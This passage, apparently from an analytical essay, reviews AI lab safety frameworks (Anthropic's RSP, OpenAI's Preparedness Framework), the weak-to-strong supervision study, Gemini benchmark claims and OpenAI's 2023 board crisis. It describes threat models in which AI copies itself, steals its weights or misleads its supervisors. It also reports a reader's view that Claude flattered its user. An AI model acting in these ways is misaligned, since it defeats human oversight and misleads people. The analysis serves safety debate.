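GPT-4's 86.4 came from five-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes five solved examples before the question. Google tested Ultra with a more elaborate method of its own, "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought":

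1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. If a large enough share of the 32 attempts agree, their answer counts.
3. If they do not, the model's single most likely answer, given without reasoning, counts instead.

The share required in the second step differs between models, and Google set it for each one on a separate set of questions. *Gemini* also includes results for both models under the same methods:

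| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Single most likely answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 attempts with reasoning | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| 32 attempts with uncertainty routing | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 |

Ultra beats GPT-4 only with Google's method. The win is real, because Google also applied the method to GPT-4, with a threshold chosen for GPT-4. But GPT-4 wins by the same margin when both models use five-shot prompting, and the headline comparison set Ultra's score with Google's method against GPT-4's five-shot score.

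Mowshowitz noticed this, and was sarcastic about a score that only just beat both 90 per cent and the human experts. He had also seen a claim that GPT-4 could reach 89 per cent with creative prompting. A commenter on *Google Gemini Announced*, a LessWrong discussion, said that about 2 per cent of MMLU's official answers are apparently wrong. With that many errors, a quarter-point lead over the experts means little.

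He then rated Gemini on a scale of GPT versions by averaging scores on the benchmarks for which Google gave a GPT-3.5 score. GPT-3.5 averaged 61, GPT-4 79.05 and Gemini Ultra 80.1. The half version between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is worth about 18 points, so Ultra's lead of about one point puts it at 4.03. He raised this to 4.1 because gains are harder at the top. Using five-shot results for both MMLU scores lowers the 4.03 to 4.01. Leaving out HellaSwag, where Google suspected GPT-4's training data gave it an unfair advantage, raises it to 4.06. By any of these figures, Google had caught up with GPT-4 but not clearly passed it. The same calculation on MMLU alone gives Grok about 3.6, slightly above Mowshowitz's guess.

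Google also published a video in which Gemini seemed to watch a man's hands and talk with him in real time, but Google had given the model still images and written prompts and put the video together afterwards. The LessWrong commenter noted that Google, in its own blog post, showed a trick with three cups as three screenshots, with worked examples in the prompt, and admitted that Gemini sometimes got it wrong. Mowshowitz seems at first to have given Google the benefit of the doubt, since a reader asked why he had said the video wasn't faked. He then changed his answer to "Yes. Just yes. Shame on Google on several levels", and noted the change at the top of the post. The video had mostly bored him even when he believed it.

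### The companies' answers to the British government

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Mowshowitz reviewed their answers in December and ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI a clear second, far ahead of the other five. He thought a published scorecard of the answers underrated OpenAI.

He judged a policy mainly by whether it committed the company to anything. Anthropic's policy included specific tests and required responses, and the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. OpenAI's answer didn't include any number or event that would force the company to act. But it focused on catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it.

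Mowshowitz liked Google DeepMind's promise to watch for models that turned out stronger than predicted during training, but the company's answer dealt almost entirely with misuse by people. Microsoft left the matter to OpenAI. He found only generic corporate language from Amazon and no real content from Inflection, a chatbot company. He was harshest on Meta, which would not promise to keep a model's weights private however capable the model became.

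### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. At each level, the company needs containment measures against the risks of merely having the model, such as theft of its weights, and deployment measures against the risks of letting people use it. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at ASL-2. A model belongs at ASL-3 if it could give practical help with a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or if it shows early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic tests for these early signs with a set of tasks. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it reaches the warning threshold if it passes half of the tasks.

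Anthropic promised to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It intended the tests to trigger a warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoids the warning at one test can therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

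If the alarm goes off, Anthropic's next step depends on what it finds:

- If the containment measures for the next level are ready, it activates them and continues training.
- If they are not ready, it pauses training and studies the model. If it decides that the test was over-cautious, it writes new tests, updates the policy and resumes.
- If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
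- If the model has already passed the next level, Anthropic locks down the weights, and its executives discuss whether to delete them.
- If a model already on the market turns out to pass the tests, Anthropic stops offering it to new customers and checks existing uses for an emergency.

Mowshowitz wanted the last step reversed, with the model shut down before the meeting was held. He was glad the policy mentioned deletion, and would have made it automatic for any model that unexpectedly reached ASL-4. The safety margins are meant to rule out such a surprise, so he thought one would mean that Anthropic's whole understanding of how capabilities grow was wrong, and that smaller steps between tests would not fix this.

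### The argument over responsible scaling

Mowshowitz refused to call any of these policies "responsible scaling". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the name implies scaling can be done responsibly and that a developer should continue by default. Mowshowitz preferred "responsible deployment policy" for Anthropic's document, because its firm commitments were about releasing models. Training would stop only if security measures were missing, and Anthropic could install those whenever it liked. Even so, one prediction market put the chance that the security commitments would make Anthropic pause for at least a month at 35 per cent.

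The policy did not define ASL-4. Anthropic promised to define it by the time it reached ASL-3, and guessed that an ASL-4 model would be the main source of national security risk in a major field, be able to copy itself in the real world, or greatly speed up AI research. Mowshowitz appreciated the guess but thought that even training a model at this level might be unsafe. He wanted Anthropic to say what would justify that risk, as well as which precautions it would take.

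He also doubted that capabilities grow smoothly. The margin of 1.5 is protective only if a fourfold increase in compute brings a predictable increase in danger. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly between two tests, or users later find a way to get more out of the model than its testers did, the margin may already be gone. He worried that a company under pressure would be tempted to use the option to declare an alarm over-cautious, but admitted that if people could not cancel an alarm, they would try not to set it off.

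METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, had helped to develop the idea of an RSP under its earlier name, ARC Evals. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it argued that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a policy because, if the tests are accurate, development stops when a dangerous ability appears and continues otherwise. METR also argued that an RSP makes a developer turn general caution into specific decisions about which abilities it could not handle and which protections to improve first. It added that companies can try out and correct tests much faster than governments can write laws, and that regulators can later use the results. METR said that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, in a passage it had revised after readers worried that it did.

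This answers the objection about undefined levels fairly well, because nobody in 2023 knew how to write good tests for ASL-4. It is a weaker answer to the objection about sudden jumps, and METR acknowledged that tests might not give reliable warnings. Mowshowitz agreed with Paul Christiano, who had contributed much of the thinking behind RSPs, that the main question was whether RSPs would make good regulation easier or harder to get. He had criticised Anthropic for portraying people who wanted a pause as extreme, so he was relieved when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the summit that RSPs were a prototype for regulation and not a replacement. Later law gives METR some support, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such safety frameworks.

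In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. METR had foreseen competitive pressure in 2023, and suggested that a policy might let a cautious company continue scaling if its rivals' scaling was dangerous enough, provided the company openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. Mowshowitz opposed such clauses because every company can point to a more reckless one. He thought a company that decided to race should have to break its policy and accept the consequences.

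### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its own detailed policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December, less than a month after its board had dismissed and reinstated Altman. The framework covers four categories of risk, each rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI rates a model both before and after adding safeguards, and the model's overall rating is its worst rating in any category. If the overall rating after safeguards is High, OpenAI may not release the model. If it is Critical, OpenAI may not develop the model further, except to make it safer.

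| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended systems unaided, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits flaws of every severity in all software, or plans and carries out new attacks given only a goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create one | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or completes the engineering itself |
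| Persuasion | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Persuades almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Autonomy | Does open-ended research tasks that are a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research with no human help |

A Preparedness team runs the tests and reports every month. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group.

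In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Mowshowitz wrote that the framework had exceeded his expectations. OpenAI would test at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase. He was also pleased that the board could now overrule a decision, which gave it "options other than firing the CEO". But he wanted all four groups to be able to veto risky decisions. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not stop it.

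He thought the Critical thresholds were much too high. A system that meets the cybersecurity threshold could perhaps take control of most of the world's computers, and he did not want OpenAI to have such a system even for internal use. The High and Critical thresholds also seemed to him too close together. He argued that an undergraduate with one biology course differs little from "anyone", because a person can learn most of the course from GPT-4 and a textbook.

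He objected most strongly to counting safeguards when deciding whether to continue training, because nobody knows that training a Critical model is safe. OpenAI did plan to act early. In one of its examples, the team forecasts a Critical cybersecurity risk six months ahead, and training stops until safeguards are ready. But the company may then build the model if the safeguards lower its rating to High, so his objection still applies. He also doubted that safeguards would deal with the underlying ability. For example, a model that refuses political requests but can still persuade people to keep a gratitude journal can presumably persuade them to buy Coca-Cola too.

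Other readers had similar complaints. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first called the framework's publication a good day for AI safety. A day later its writer added that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. Another post there, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, also recommended safety vetoes and possibly lowering the autonomy thresholds.

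OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories instead of four and no longer includes persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz stood by essentially everything he had written in 2023 and objected that the new version applied only to dangers OpenAI could name and measure in advance. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was more favorable about the structure and welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but found the safeguards against them inadequate.

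### Superalignment and weak-to-strong generalization

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a separate Superalignment team to work on the problem of controlling superintelligent systems, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The problem was difficult because developers train models partly by having people judge their answers, and people will not be able to judge a system much more capable than they are.

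No such system existed to experiment on, so the team used an analogy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a small model plays the human supervisor and a large one plays the superhuman student. The researchers first trained the weak model on correct answers and measured its performance. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the strong model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

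(strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 70 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels and 80 per cent when trained on correct ones. The strong model has then recovered (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or half, of the gap. A result of zero would mean that it did no better than the weak model, and a result of one would mean that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

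The team tested this on language tasks, chess puzzles and predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it, according to congchan's *Paper Reading Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a set of notes on the paper. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports a better result, close to the performance of GPT-3.5. To get it, the researchers had to add a training step that encouraged the strong model to keep its own confident answers when they differed from its supervisor's.

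Mowshowitz found the work welcome but underwhelming. He was very sceptical of the general approach but allowed that he might be wrong, and he hoped a concrete experiment would expose its flaws early. In his post on the Preparedness Framework, he had warned that methods that work on current models will probably fail on superintelligent ones. The experiment is open to this criticism because GPT-4 had already been trained on much human writing about similar tasks, so the weak labels may only have had to indicate which task to do. Nobody can supply similar writing by superhuman authors. GPT-4 also had no apparent reason to mislead its teacher, whereas a superintelligent system might.

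OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Later press reports put its share of the company's computing power at between 1 and 2 per cent, which OpenAI disputes. Part of the difference may come from what each side counts. The pledge was for 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that amount became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more.

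## The firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and lost the fight that followed. A month later, Mowshowitz praised the company's Preparedness Framework for giving the board options short of firing the chief executive. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Its directors could hire and fire the chief executive and choose new directors. They owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to shareholders, and OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit. The mission was to make sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can.

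The board had six members that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who co-led the Superalignment team. The three from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University.

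### Five days in November

Mowshowitz posted *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* on Monday 20 November, in the middle of the crisis. His list of events runs roughly as follows:

- Friday 17 November: at 3:28 p.m. Eastern time, the board fires Altman in a video call without Brockman. It says publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, OpenAI's most important partner, gets one minute's warning. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive.
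- Saturday and Sunday: the directors let two deadlines for their resignation pass. Altman visits the office wearing a guest badge. Murati tries to rehire him, and the board replaces her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft says that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research team there. Sutskever announces that he deeply regrets his part in the firing. He and Murati join 505 of the 770 employees in a letter saying they may leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns.

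The dispute ended on the night of 21 November, when the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-head of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

Mowshowitz promised in the post to collect facts instead of interpreting them, and admitted that "to a large extent" nobody knew what had happened. He mentioned a rumour that a secret research breakthrough had driven events, but said there was no concrete evidence for it. He nevertheless gave his opinion that Altman had handled the situation very well and that Shear was an excellent choice, and he ended by saying that the story had no villains. He called the removal "massively botched", whatever its justification. He could safely say so even on the Monday, because the board either had good reasons that it needed to share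 or had none.

Mowshowitz lists as something "we do know" that the board felt Altman was moving too quickly and with too little concern for safety. This claim is less well supported. He gives no source for it, and further down the list he quotes Shear, who had checked before taking the job and reported that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety.

### "The Battle of the Board"

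Two days later Mowshowitz offered an interpretation in "The Battle of the Board", the post he has referred readers to ever since. He stressed that nobody outside knew the directors' motives. His argument has seven steps:

1. The board had only one real power, which was to choose people: the chief executive and its own members. Firing a chief executive does so much damage that he can often count on the board to hesitate, and he can arrange things so that firing him would hurt even more.
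2. The directors disagreed about the company. Altman could rely on Brockman. Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley wanted OpenAI to be more cautious and less like a big technology firm. Sutskever could go either way.
3. In October, Toner and two co-authors published a paper on how companies signal their intentions. It rated Anthropic's signals of caution above OpenAI's and observed that ChatGPT had set off a race. Altman told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded her, because criticism from a director was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought the paper a trifle that hardly anyone had noticed.
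4. Altman used the paper to try to remove Toner. Without her there would be five directors, and with Sutskever's vote he would have had a majority of three to two and could have picked the next members.
5. Sutskever sided with the other three instead. For the moment they had four votes, and could either fire Altman or watch him take control.
6. They fired him and then kept silent. Mowshowitz guessed that they had many small examples and no decisive one, and feared that people would judge the whole list by its weakest item. Explaining might also have exposed them to lawsuits.
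7. The staff therefore heard mainly from Altman's side and revolted. Each side would rather see OpenAI break up than leave the other in control of it, so they had to agree on new directors.

Toner made her best-known remark when executives told the board that it could not let the company die. She answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Mowshowitz took her to mean that an OpenAI under Altman's unchecked control might be worse for the mission than no OpenAI. One reader found support for her in the company's charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project is close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Mowshowitz understood her logic but could hardly believe that she had said this aloud to the executives.

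Readers on LessWrong criticized the fifth step in particular. One wrote that it would be strange to say that a boss who disagrees with an employee must either fire him immediately or let him do whatever he wants. Others suggested that the four directors could have called a full meeting and let Altman answer, or filled the empty seats with people who shared their views. Mowshowitz replied that leaving Altman in office after such a vote of no confidence would not have been stable, though he conceded that he would have considered the option carefully. The option looks better than he allowed, because the four votes that fired Altman could also have appointed two independent directors, and Sutskever's change of mind would then not have been decisive.

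Another reader accepted most of the account but not the claim that "Altman started it". This reader argued that no outsider knew who had moved first, and that a historian should identify inferences as such. A third distrusted the main source, the New York Times, because it had placed the dispute over Toner's paper where readers would assume it caused the firing, but had never stated that it did.

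### The follow-up posts

In *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, Mowshowitz went through the official statements. Altman wrote that his leadership team was clearly ready to run the company without him, and Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI would have been fine if everyone had accepted the firing. A reader replied that polite chief executives say this about their teams, and that nobody else would raise money as well as Altman. The more lasting question in the post is whether a board could ever fire Altman. The philosopher Toby Ord thought the crisis had shown that it could not. Mowshowitz agreed with Rob Bensinger's narrower conclusion that the staff would not follow a board that gave no reasons.

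*OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story* appeared in December, after several newspapers and magazines had published their own accounts. According to people who spoke to The New York Times, Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and McCauley called this "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. Mowshowitz considered the allegation decisive if true, because a chief executive who lies to directors about one another to change the board must be removed.

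Mowshowitz was less careful with a second report. When he was fired, Altman asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive, but within hours he was fighting the board. Mowshowitz called this a clear lie. A commenter pointed out that Altman had promised to support the interim chief executive, not the board, and had stayed on good terms with Murati and Shear. Altman may also have changed his mind.

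The leaks also cast doubt on how united the staff was. Employees told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, that colleagues felt pressured to sign the letter, and that a planned share sale at a valuation of $86 billion gave them a strong reason to save the company. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" denied this and described hundreds of people in a backyard, angry and eager to sign. Mowshowitz thought both accounts could be true of different signatories.

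### Later evidence about Altman's conduct

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, in an interview that Hetzner (2024) reported for Fortune. She repeated that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. Mowshowitz's notes on the interview, *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, list further complaints: that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it false information about safety procedures. Mowshowitz asked for clarification and reported that Altman had withheld information about ChatGPT and the fund but had not lied about them. He didn't think the ChatGPT omission was very serious by itself, because nobody had expected the product to take off.

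The safety complaints became more specific in 2025 with reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #12*. Altman had told the board that a joint safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He had also told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the panel's review, but the company's top lawyer denied saying this. Hagey also identified Sutskever as the director Altman had misinformed about McCauley's view of Toner.

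Her reporting helps show why the directors had no explanation ready after discussing the firing for weeks, a question Mowshowitz had left open in 2024. Much of their evidence had come from Murati, and they kept quiet partly to protect her. But when they asked Murati to replace Altman, they did not tell even her why they had fired him, and she soon turned against them.

In March 2024 Murati denied ever having approached the board about Altman, but said she had answered when directors asked her for feedback. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that in 2026 she told The New Yorker she had passed her observations on to the directors, and still defended doing so. The two statements are compatible, although the first left many people thinking she had played no part.

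She also gave recorded testimony in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. She said she worried that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court did not rule on whether such testimony was true.

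### Who started it

Sutskever's deposition for the same lawsuit, taken in October 2025, is harder to reconcile with the 2023 account. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he would not call this planning because it had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. Several directors then left. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opens by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. According to Newsday, Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision to remove Altman.

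The wish to remove Altman predated Toner's paper by many months. "The Battle of the Board" describes Sutskever as the swing vote whose cooperation the others needed, but by his own account he wanted Altman dismissed before they did and waited until there were enough votes. Altman was also not alone in wanting Toner removed. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her because he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper.

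Part of the original claim still holds. Sutskever had one of six votes and could not remove Altman without Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. If those three learned that Altman was misquoting one of them to remove another, that would help explain why they acted in November instead of trying again to improve their oversight. On this reading, Altman's move affected the timing, while the case against him came from years of complaints about how he ran the company. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (2025), Mowshowitz presents both causes but does not say that this changes his earlier account.

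### Safety and the effective altruists

In the same post, however, he writes that the attempt to fire Altman was "mostly not a fight over AI safety", and says that this was his view at the time. His account in 2023 was less clear-cut. He described a long struggle over the company's direction, in which three directors wanted more caution, and listed product launches, price cuts and lobbying against the EU AI Act among the things they could reasonably hold against Altman. Other observers went further, including the programmer Simon Willison (2023), who thought that reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel strongly supported the theory of a clash between commercial speed and safety research.

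Later evidence favours Mowshowitz's later view of the immediate cause. Toner wrote in November 2023 that the directors had acted because they could not supervise the company, not to slow its work. At the trial she described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause. But safety was still a factor, because several of the alleged deceptions were about safety reviews. Sutskever also concluded that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". *OpenAI #16* quotes this line from The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation. The directors fired Altman because they did not trust him, and their mission made that distrust more serious than it would have been at an ordinary company.

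A cruder version of the safety theory blamed effective altruists. Within a week of the firing, RealClearBooks' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* (2023) described "a handful of decel cult members" taking over the nonprofit. Mowshowitz has called this a false narrative that Altman's allies spread to discredit people worried about existential risk. He is right that the story is false, since the main complaints came from Sutskever and Murati, two of OpenAI's own executives, but he offers much less evidence that anyone created it deliberately. Hagey's account opens with the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman at dinner that effective altruists had taken over the company, and Mowshowitz accepts that Thiel may well have believed this.

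Sutskever's deposition added some apparent support for the theory. He said that in the days after the firing, the board briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner disputes his account. Even if he is right, the talks came after the decision to fire Altman and cannot have caused it.

### The case for Altman

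Altman's best defence comes from the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired in December 2023 to review the events. It examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (2024), WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion but hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

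Mowshowitz doubted that this was a real investigation, partly because a witness told The Washington Post that the firm had offered no confidential way to share information. That is a good reason to doubt that the investigation found everything, but it does not rebut the criticism of the old board's procedure, which Sutskever's deposition supports. Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati, as did his stories about Altman's earlier career and about what the lawyers had said. He said it "didn't occur" to him to check them with the other people involved. He has since learned how important first-hand knowledge is, and he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

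The reliance on Murati weakens the memo more than it weakens the whole case against Altman. Toner had checked the safety approvals herself, McCauley knew what she had or had not said about Toner, and Murati later described Altman's behaviour under her own name. But a person could believe most of the charges and still think the firing was a mistake. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing the staff letter.

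Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, came close to that position in 2024. He thought the directors' decision was wrong but not absurd, and that, having acted, they owed everyone a convincing explanation. By late 2025 he viewed Altman more warmly and predicted that history would find him "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Mowshowitz thought the testimony clearly contradicted this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board". He also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his removal, and pointed out that the board had asked him back the next morning, according to the Daily Journal.

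Whether a chief executive who lies to directors must lose his job is a matter of judgement, but Mowshowitz treats it as closer to a rule. According to the AI models he consulted in 2024, a reprimand and new procedures might have been enough. In 2025 he gave Hagey's article to Claude and reported its answer that the firing was justified and necessary from the board's perspective. A reader replied that a prompt like his would get a flattering yes whatever the article contained. Mowshowitz has never thought Altman the worst available choice. In 2024 he said he would take Altman "in a heartbeat" over the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral.

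### The winner and the new board

In 2023 Mowshowitz called Altman's performance masterful in "The Battle of the Board", and that December he thought universities should teach how Altman's side had shaped the press coverage. By 2025 he had decided that Altman won because his opponents played badly. He now stressed that Altman had also made a mistake. The board had once had nine members, at least five of them loyal to Altman, and Altman had let three allies leave without replacing them.

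This is the better reading of the firing itself, since the board lost Murati's support by telling her nothing, and Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. But the board's mistakes don't mean that Altman played badly. He still had to keep the employees, the investors and Microsoft together for five days, and The New Yorker described a "war room" at his house, where he was on calls for more than twelve hours a day. Mowshowitz has not entirely dropped the older view. In November 2025 he called the scapegoating of effective altruism "a brilliant response".

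His opinion of the new board changed much more. In November 2023 he wrote that Altman had not obtained a board he obviously controlled and that the fight was "far from over". The December leaks made him optimistic. D'Angelo had suggested Summers, and once Summers was on the list, Altman gave up his demand for a seat and accepted an independent investigation. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board with three new directors who had no known views on AI. Mowshowitz saw no strong ties between them and Altman but thought they would probably let him do as he liked. A year later Mowshowitz wrote that Altman effectively controlled OpenAI.

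Some reasons for doubt were visible from the start. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Summers had spoken with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, before joining the board. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about having made his return conditional on a new board that Nadella approved. But consulting a major partner in an emergency doesn't amount to letting Altman choose his supervisors, and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, kept his seat.

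The handling of the investigation is stronger evidence against the board's independence. According to The New Yorker, WilmerHale never produced a written report. Altman told the magazine he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said the doubts about the review might make another one necessary.
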